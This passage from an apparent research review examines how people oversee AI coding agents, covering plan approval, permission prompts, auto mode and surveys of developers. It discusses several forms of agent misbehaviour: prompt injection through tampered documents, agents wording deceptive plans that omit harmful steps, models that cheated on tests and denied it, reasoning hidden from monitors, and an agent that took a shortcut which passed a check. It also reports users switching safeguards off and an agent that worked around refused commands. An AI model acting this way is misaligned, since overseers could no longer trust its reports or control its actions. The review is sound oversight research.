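| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. About 11 people saw each page in each condition, so the individual figures are rough. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' observation that people nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it and otherwise tended to accept what it did. Operator seldom asked, and did so at sensitive moments, whereas Anthropic's testers answered dozens of prompts, presumably mostly about routine commands.

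People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That is a sensible policy for an overseer, but every page in the study contained a manipulation, so the results don't show how much harmless work it would also stop.

People overseeing the agent also looked mainly at what it had selected and noticed less of the rest of the page. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered no 66% of the time after overseeing the agent and 59% after working alone. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," said one participant about choosing a product. Eight people described switching between the agent's written account and the live page, sometimes missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent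 had made a choice. An overseer in this position can stop a bad purchase but is unlikely to notice a better product in another tab.

### Agents that an attacker has turned

Manipulation is harder to notice when it reaches people through the agent than when they can see it directly, as they could on Tang and colleagues' pages. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker compromises an agent and the agent passes false or harmful results on to its user. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each three of nine tasks. Every task contained an attack. A recruitment agent overrated a candidate because of instructions hidden in a CV. A travel agent added $10 to the price of one transport company so that its rival looked cheaper. An agent acting as a secretary copied a note about heart surgery into a flight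 booking.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. How many noticed depended on the kind of warning they had seen.

| Warning | Noticed something |
| --- | --- |
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

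Overall, 14.1% noticed something. Li and colleagues report that 2.7% could correctly describe the attack, but this seems to be the figure for the disclaimer alone, since they give 17.2% for the alert.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. One table also gives a higher figure for participants who perceived an attack, 85 of 303 (28%). The lower figures may be rates per task, with 28% as the share of people who noticed at least one of their three attacks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even by the higher figure, 72% of participants did not notice an attack.

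These figures don't measure how often people would catch an attack when approving an agent's work, because participants weren't approving plans or actions. Someone might stop a suspicious payment without mentioning it in a survey. Every task also included an attack, so some participants who said they were unsure might have said the same about honest output.

The differences between tasks are probably more reliable than the overall rate. The interrupting alert raised the rate at which people noticed the fault from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it searched the web. The rate rose less for the travel task (8% to 15%) and for email (9% to 15%). A reader can see the fault in the letter, an odd spelling of "University", at a glance. But even after an alert, people need something to compare the agent's answer with, and a traveller would have to look up the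 fare elsewhere to discover that the price was false.

The stronger warnings also made many of the people who still missed the attack trust the agent more, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. An approval window could easily give the same impression.

Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of the experts and 9.6% of the others noticed something (roughly 5 people out of 69 and 11 out of 114). The difference is far too small to support the claim. The results do suggest that expertise gave little protection here, whereas it helped the programmers who had to find silent defects in code. Knowing Python, which helps someone find faults in Python code, doesn't help much in telling whether an attacker has tampered with the documents the agent read.

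### Why a deceptive plan is harder to catch than a flawed one

The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment misled people because an outsider had tampered with what the agents read, remembered or used. None of the agents tailored what it said to the reader. An agent that wrote a plan to get it approved could, which makes deception a different problem from error.

If an honest agent forgets to back up a database before moving it, its plan will list the move but no backup, and a competent reader can see what is missing. An agent that means to destroy the data can write "back up the database" as step 1 and never do it, which makes its plan look better than the honest one. Because the agent writes the plan, it can include or leave out anything the overseer has learned to look for.

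The earlier model, in which an overseer rejects plans that look too suspicious, shows how much this matters. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a deceptive agent can word its bad plans carefully enough to lower their average suspicion score from 2 towards 0, the average for sound plans.

| Average score of bad plans | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (no attempt to hide) | 84% | 16% |
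| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| 0 (same as sound plans) | 16% | 16% |

In the bottom row the overseer does no better than someone who rejects 16% of plans at random. The result doesn't depend on the bell curves. For anyone who decides from the text alone,

*c* − *f* ≤ *D*,

where *c* and *f* are again the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and *D* is the total variation distance between deceptive and sound plans. That distance is 1 if the two kinds of plan never share a text, and 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either. When an agent submits exactly the plan that an honest agent would have written, *D* is 0 and the two rates must be equal, because the same words get the same response. More time, training or care can't change that. The overseer needs evidence from somewhere else.

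A plan can deceive without containing a lie. In the invoice example, "Send the report to the auditor" would be true but would leave out the fact that matters, so a reader who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong.

Asking an agent for more detail still leaves the user relying on the agent's own account. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them computer security tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating on a test is very different from plotting against a user, but the denials show that an agent's account of its own conduct can be false.

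Another idea is to read the working that a model writes down before it answers, in the hope that a hidden purpose would show up there. This is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including their need to write out hard reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this much without writing may not need to write down why it chose a particular plan.

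Automatic reviewers can also be fooled when they see too little. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) found that models from 2025 and earlier with no extra training always judged a deceptive assistant harmless when shown one round of a game at a time.

Attackers can also sometimes falsify what an approval request displays. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one that runs.

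There are two reasons to think deception will often fail. First, the agent has to guess what the overseer knows, and people know a lot about their own work that no agent has seen. For example, a plan that seems perfect may still mention a customer who left last year. Second, the agent eventually has to act, and a record kept by separate software will show that a backup is missing even if the plan promised one. The record helps only if someone compares it with the plan before the damage is done.

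Software could make the comparison automatically and refuse any action that the approved plan doesn't cover. A deceptive agent would then have to either list a harmful step, where the overseer might see it, or omit it and be unable to take it. The approved plan would limit the agent even if the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent was honest. The protection depends on how specific the steps are. "Delete the three log files from March" leaves little room for anything else, but "tidy up the project folder" could cover deleting almost anything in it.

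## Usage records of deployed agents

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026, and no other company seems to have released anything similar. Both come from people working on their own projects, unlike the results of most of the experiments. But nobody has established which of those plans and commands were bad, so the figures don't show how often users catch bad ones.

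### Why developers reject so many plans

Part of the gap comes from the buttons available. According to Anthropic's documentation, the only way to refuse at the plan prompt is "No, keep planning", after which the developer tells the agent what to change. Developers press this button both when they like the plan but want one more test and when they spot a step that would wipe a database. A permission prompt covers a single command, so there is much less for the developer to change.

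One task can also produce several rejections, as when a developer asks for changes twice before approving a plan. If developers rejected 39% of versions and kept asking for changes until they were satisfied, they would see an average of 1/0.61, or about 1.6, versions per task and would eventually approve a plan for every task. The same rejection rate could also come from people who abandon about four tasks in ten.

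Most of the rejected plans were probably not faulty in a strict sense. In the test of OpenAI models described earlier, GPT-5-mini wrote a faulty plan about 2.5% of the time. If Claude Code's plans were faulty that often and developers rejected every faulty one, they would still be rejecting 37% of the sound plans ((0.39 − 0.025)/0.975). But that test counted mostly formal faults. A well-formed plan can still rest on a misunderstanding of the request, which may be much more common in open-ended programming. Developers probably also reject plans because of their preferences, since the Magentic-UI users who edited plans mostly added things they wanted.

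Developers have also often asked for the plan, whereas permission prompts interrupt them. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, plan mode shows people the whole plan at the start because they tune out repeated prompts. The 39% figure suggests that people at least engage with the plan.

Developers engage with finished work much as they do with plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. So developers often object to plans and results, which concern what they want, but rarely to the commands the agent runs to get there.

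Developers who object often may still miss subtle faults. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. But an automatic scanner found that those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Neither comparison is exact, because the two groups may have been writing different kinds of software and language models classified the pushback.

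A log that kept the text of each plan and what followed could separate the possible meanings of a rejection.

| Why the developer chose "No" | Evidence that would identify it |
| --- | --- |
| Caught an error | The next version removes or repairs a step that an independent expert also considers wrong |
| Changed or added a preference | The next version differs, but the expert considers both versions sound |
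| Wanted more detail | The next version has the same steps with more explanation |
| Didn't want the work done | No new version follows, and the developer stops or does something else |

Even this would give only the number of flawed plans that developers caught. To estimate the share they caught, the experts would also have to grade a sample of approved plans without knowing what the developer had decided.

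### Plans that developers saved

Some developers publish their agents' plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, looking in folders named for the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. It found 85 plans in ten projects. Sixty-six came from a single Salesforce project, and one developer contributed 64 of those, so the collection mostly reflects one person's habits.

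These plans are far longer than the two-step plans typical of Magentic-UI. They average 876 words, and the longest has 5,227. A developer reading 240 words a minute would need nearly four minutes for the average plan and about 22 minutes for the longest, without opening any of the files mentioned in them.

The plans are also quite specific. Abubakar and colleagues found sections on implementation steps in 54 of the 85 plan files and on the files and locations involved in 46. One plan, for moving a project's automated tests from one service to another, names the files concerned and calls for checking that the new service works before retiring the old one. A competent reader could notice if that precaution were missing. But only 40 of the plans have a section on testing, and none of the nine recurring kinds of section that the researchers identified covers risks or how to undo the work, which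 someone deciding whether to approve a plan would expect to be told.

Developers rarely revised a plan after saving it. Of the 85 files, 78 appear in only one commit (a saved set of changes). That doesn't contradict the 39% rejection rate, because the public history starts when the developer saves the file, and the developer may have rejected several drafts before then. Abubakar and colleagues also couldn't see plans that developers had deleted or never shared. They regard most of the files as temporary records of a task, which makes them a poor guide to what the agent did, since it may have changed course later.

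### How users get rid of the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such a rule can be as narrow as allowing only a code formatter. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger, so allowing an interpreter permits nearly as much as allowing every command. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about a quarter of all users did.

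Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The second figure is more informative, because the first combines a drastic step with what may be a mild one. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users caught 13.6% of those they saw, as the paid testers did, human review would stop at most about 10% of them. The broad rules would reduce that further.

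OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

Trębacz and colleagues also show how much the number of prompts depends on the product. Of 10,000 actions in their illustration, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. The 99.1% approval rate they report is for an automatic reviewer, so it can't be compared with the 97% for people using Claude Code. Google, Microsoft and Cursor don't seem to have published figures of either kind.

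The rules and bypasses also make changes in the approval rate hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93% in March 2026, and it rose to 97% in less than five months. Growing use of allow rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove the commands that people always approve. If the least patient users turned the checks off, that should also have lowered it by leaving a more careful group to answer prompts. Something else must have outweighed both effects. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, new users may have been less careful, or people may have grown tired of the prompts. Anthropic may also have counted differently. It doesn't explain the change, so the rise isn't good evidence of growing carelessness.

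### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

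Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. But they may have stopped checking, and may interrupt more only because they no longer get a prompt where they could say no.

A rough calculation tests whether the missing prompts could explain the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt a share *m* of turns when they approve actions by hand and a share *a* when approval is automatic, whatever their experience. If sessions of both kinds have about the same number of turns, then

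0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%.

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. The same people would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval, which is hard to believe. Something else probably changes with experience, though it need not be vigilance. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes their behavior.

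Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about three turns out of 100. This is real supervision, but mostly of the quality of the work. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, although "doing too much" may include some overreach.

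Interrupting an agent also works only if the action takes long enough for someone to notice it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder in much less time. For most actions this doesn't matter. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. For the other actions, watching and stepping in may well be a better use of attention than approving each step. But asking first makes the most sense for the 0.8%, because an interruption would come too late.

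People were also less involved in harder tasks. In the same data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from an analytics company's clients. It ends a turn whenever a person types something, so long turns have little human activity almost by definition. This may explain why it appears to show a much steeper decline, with a person active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Its figures on output are more useful. Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, around 11 times as many as long turns with close supervision. Anyone who skips the approval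 prompts, intending to check the result instead, therefore has a lot of code to read.

An agent can also involve a person by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite: the agent asked questions in about 3% of turns, a share they call surprisingly low, while users interrupted in about 4.5%. The developers in their sample had chosen to publish their logs and may not be typical, but because the two studies disagree, it is unsafe to rely on the agent to ask when it needs help.

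For ordinary mistakes, the evidence favours Anthropic's view that experienced users have changed how they supervise. It provides little information about rare dangerous actions, where complacency would do the most damage. Researchers could repeat the paid-tester experiment with consenting users, both new and experienced, with some approving by hand and others automatically. If experienced users are monitoring the agent, they should notice a planted command at least as often as new users.

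### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm that occurs under manual and automatic approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that allow their data to be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

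Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they can be misleading if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other. In this invented example, auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions.

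| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it had or how many the systems flagged. The comparison may also understate auto mode's advantage, because auto mode is meant for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm in a single session.

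Auto mode was still optional, so users had also chosen their mode. Those who tried auto mode early may have been more skilled or had better backups. They may have been using better models, because auto mode doesn't support some older Claude models that people could still run with manual approval. If the older models made more dangerous mistakes, manual approval would look worse even if the people using it were just as careful.

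The grading model may also have wrongly counted some harm in auto mode as requested by the user. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The grading model had to make almost the same judgement when it scored how explicitly the user had asked. If it made the same mistake, auto mode's 2.4% would leave out some of the harm that got past the classifier. Human graders who didn't know the mode could check this on a sample, but Anthropic doesn't mention any such check.

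It's also unclear how much of the harm under manual approval came from commands that a person saw and approved. The allow rules were so broad that some harmful commands may have run without a prompt. The comparison is still relevant to a company choosing a default, because the company has to consider how people really use manual approval, including their allow rules. It is much weaker evidence about how well people judge the requests they see.

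### The change of default

Anthropic used these findings to justify changing Claude Code's default. When it introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another default could keep it.

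The company's argument also changed. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and auto mode did better. Both statements can be true because they compare auto mode with different users. A single default has to serve both those who review carefully and those who don't, and Anthropic concluded from the 97% approval rate that many users weren't reviewing each command.

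An update on 25 September extended the auto mode default to every plan, according to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a developer's guide in Chinese (timwei, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence Anthropic published covers only Claude Code. People who use an agent for email or paperwork may have no equivalent of a programmer's tests and saved versions, so mistakes the automatic reviewer misses could be harder for them to find and reverse.

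Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, on every plan and every cloud provider that offers the product. Anthropic's documentation lists some exceptions. Organisations using its configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Scripts that run Claude Code with no person present also start in Manual mode, and the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Developers who choose Manual mode can easily leave it, because the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

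Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In the February study, however, Anthropic called the agent's own stops an important kind of oversight. With fewer questions and few permission prompts, approving the plan may be the only decision that a developer who uses plan mode is routinely asked to make before the work is done.

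## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

Usage logs record what people clicked but not why, so researchers have asked developers how they supervise agents, and sometimes watched them do it. Many say they are careful with the plan and the finished code, but less careful with the permission requests in between.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

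| Developers who | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
| --- | --- |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The gap between 61% and 67% could easily be chance. The survey is so small that careful code reviewers could be much more careful about the agent's actions than other developers are, or slightly less careful. It does show that many people who check an agent's code thoroughly don't check what the agent does along the way. A command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code they review.

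The share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Destructive commands, personal data and changes to live systems fell in between. Overall, 64% of developers reported this habit for at least one of the seven types of action. If their answers for the seven types had been unrelated, that figure would have been above 80%, even with every type at the lowest rate of 21%. The lower figure suggests that some developers often approve many types of action without close review, while others do so for none.

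Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with their approval habits for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy was weakly to moderately correlated with more approval without close review (0.16 to 0.43). Developers who left more of the planning to the agent reported approving without close review more often for all seven types of action. They were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. People who don't take part in planning may therefore also lose much of the protection that action approval offers.

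Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Those who knew of an incident or worrying practice had about three times the odds of often approving without close review, compared with those who didn't, and 2.8 times the odds after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Learning about incidents doesn't necessarily make people careless, since people who approve loosely have more chances to see an agent go wrong and may have learned about the danger that way. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent.

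Approving without close review can also be sensible, for example when the action is familiar and easy to undo. Wu and colleagues asked about habits but didn't ask about mistakes or allow rules. A developer whose allow rules let the agent run a type of command without asking may have answered very differently from one who still sees every request.

Developers reported stepping in mostly to correct the work. They did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or made more changes than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers who had stepped in over excessive changes were more likely to want the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan (59%, compared with 34% of the others).

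### What people look at before they allow an action

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked for particular details, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

People took more care with some requests than others, depending on what the agent asked to do. Three-quarters paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to allow an action that only read files. Large majorities were also more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or its access had clear limits. About two-thirds were less willing if the request didn't fit the task.

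Many people also would never let an agent have sensitive data (62%), email or other personal information (59%), or administrator rights (56%). These limits protect people only if they recognise a request that crosses one. A developer who refuses to share passwords may still approve a harmless-looking script that reads the password file, especially if they check only the script's name.

Self-reports are a poor measure of attention, partly because the answers depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Some may count habits such as checking the file name as paying close attention. People may also overstate their care because they know they are supposed to be careful.

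Surveys and interviews can't measure what share of dangerous commands people catch, even when everyone answers honestly, because people can't report a command they approved without noticing it was dangerous. The programmers who missed silent defects in the earlier experiment were mostly confident in their work. Interviews are much better for learning why people approve something.

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that the requests were worrying at first, but "I stopped caring" once the requests began to look similar. Another approved requests without much thought when in a rush. Repeated approvals can therefore come from habit, tiredness or a deadline, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating them as a stable preference. For example, if a developer approves 30 deletions on the evening before a deadline, a permission system that learns from past decisions might infer that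 the developer always wants deletions to go ahead.

Some repeated approvals do express trust. In the survey, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. But a record of clicks doesn't show whether an approval came from trust, so the system would need other evidence, such as the developer's answer when asked whether to allow similar actions in future.

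The effort of supervising agents may also encourage people to accept work they don't understand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved an agent's code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they did this (correlation 0.22). This fits the theory that supervision wears people out, but a one-time survey can't show whether the strain came before the approvals.

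A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Refusing one command leaves the agent free to look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish "don't read my password file" from "don't try anything that needs my password". A plan makes the broader objection easier to raise, because it describes the approach and not just one command.

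### Before, during and after the agent's work

Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, identifies four forms of oversight:

- Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete or by writing a file of standing instructions.
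- They plan together with the agent by revising its plan, breaking up the task or writing a difficult piece of code for it to build on.
- They monitor the agent live, following its log and stopping it if necessary.
- They review the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing the result and rarely monitored an agent live. Dhanorkar and her co-authors think this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Stopping an agent midway didn't always help. One developer couldn't get an agent back on track by redirecting it and had to rewrite the prompt and start again.

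Surveys a year later had different results. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Agents now work for longer, which gives people more to watch and more reason to step in. But respondents who only glance at the screen occasionally can truthfully give the same answer as those who follow every step.

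Several of the 17 developers also relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work. They assumed the agent had followed it, so checking the plan could replace some of the much harder work of checking the code. One said they looked at the plan, objected if they disliked something, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This is efficient if the agent keeps to its plan, but if it doesn't, the assumption undermines both plan approval and output review.

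Some developers took similar shortcuts with tests, treating a pass as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Others were stricter. A developer working on part of a larger system personally approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

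Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had sought out heavy users. The interviews show that some people who know agents well take these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are.

### Why some developers work hardest on the plan

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then analysed 102 Reddit discussions. In an older theory of supervision by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a person first makes a plan and then translates it into commands for a machine. Park and colleagues found that with a coding agent, the written plan usually serves as the command, so any mistake or gap in the plan becomes part of the agent's instructions.

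Developers also put effort into the plan to save work later, going well beyond approving or rejecting what the agent proposed. Some said a good plan meant fewer corrections later, or let them leave an agent running while they supervised others. Some also used planning to understand a feature before the agent built it.

| What they did to the plan | Example from the discussions |
| --- | --- |
| Exposed assumptions | Had the agent question them until nothing was unclear, or had a second model criticise the plan |
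| Set boundaries | Listed the files the agent could change and the work it must not start |
| Defined "done" | Required a particular test to pass and no changes outside a named file |
| Divided the work | Split a feature into smaller pieces than they would have used when coding by hand |

Exposing assumptions helps the developer find misunderstandings before the agent starts. The other three steps make it easier to notice if the agent later departs from the plan. Software can check a limit such as "nothing outside this file changes". Catching departures is useful because the developers reported that agents changed the agreed criteria, added work nobody had requested, or drifted further from the goal over long sessions.

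Putting a limit in the plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. One developer pointed out that an agent can give written guidance less and less weight as a session fills with other material. That developer preferred a hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point whether or not the agent treats it as relevant. Others repeated the plan at every step.

Planning well may also lead people to watch the agent less. That is often the purpose, but a developer may then not discover a departure from the plan until the work is finished. One of the 19 developers said a plan could never capture everything they intended, and that they saw some of the agent's guesses only when they reviewed the result.

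Park and colleagues didn't test whether these methods reduce errors. They chose the 102 discussions with the most passages about supervision from the 4,390 that had at least one, so the methods may be typical only of people who care a great deal about the subject. The Excel experiment described earlier found little difference between work done with and without a planning stage, although its tasks were smaller than many software projects.

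Other surveys do suggest that developers want to stay involved in planning. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey of 171 agent users on who should do various parts of the work. For developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan, 54% answered only or mainly the human, 31% both equally and 15% only or mainly the agent. For the final decision that a change was ready to release, 86% chose the human. But 43% said that splitting work into pieces a person can review should fall mainly or entirely to the agent, compared with 27% who chose the human. The agent would then decide how much a person had to check at a time. The sample was mostly German and not representative. The survey also asked who *should* do the work, so the answers may describe ideals more than daily practice.

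### Scientists checking an agent's analysis

Almost all the people in these surveys and interviews are software developers. They have tests and saved versions to fall back on, and they are more likely than other users to understand a technical request.

Passi and Singh studied a partly different group, a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. The team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept. It gave the agents repeatable tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

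In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it traced how the agent had reached the answer.

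Approving a plan might not have prevented this, because the agent could have proposed to calculate an average for each fly, which would have been correct, and still taken the shortcut. An overseer who checked only the final number would have missed it too. The overseer needed a record of what the agent had done, which can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite another study in which a team of five agents produced a 7,230-word log while answering one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading it would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

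A quicker check is to look for something that must be true if the analysis is right. In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked a graph to see whether the left and right front legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. But this check could miss mistakes that left the graph looking plausible. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by a frame.

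These scientists designed the tasks and were looking for failures, so they were probably more thorough than people using an agent for their own work. Passi and Singh describe selected cases and don't report how many errors the team missed. Passi also co-wrote the study based on interviews with 17 developers, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to specify in advance. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps and background. Some of the team worried that a long prompt would make the test too easy by giving away the solution. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. For someone overseeing real work, specifying the method helps because it leaves the agent less to guess. But a plan detailed enough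 to rule out the single-fly shortcut takes longer to write and check, and its writer has to foresee the shortcut.

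## Case reports of approval that failed, was ignored or worked

Public incident reports describe particular occasions when an agent did damage, whereas surveys and interviews record what people say they usually do. The reports often show whether anyone had a chance to stop the agent.

### 290 reports of misused files

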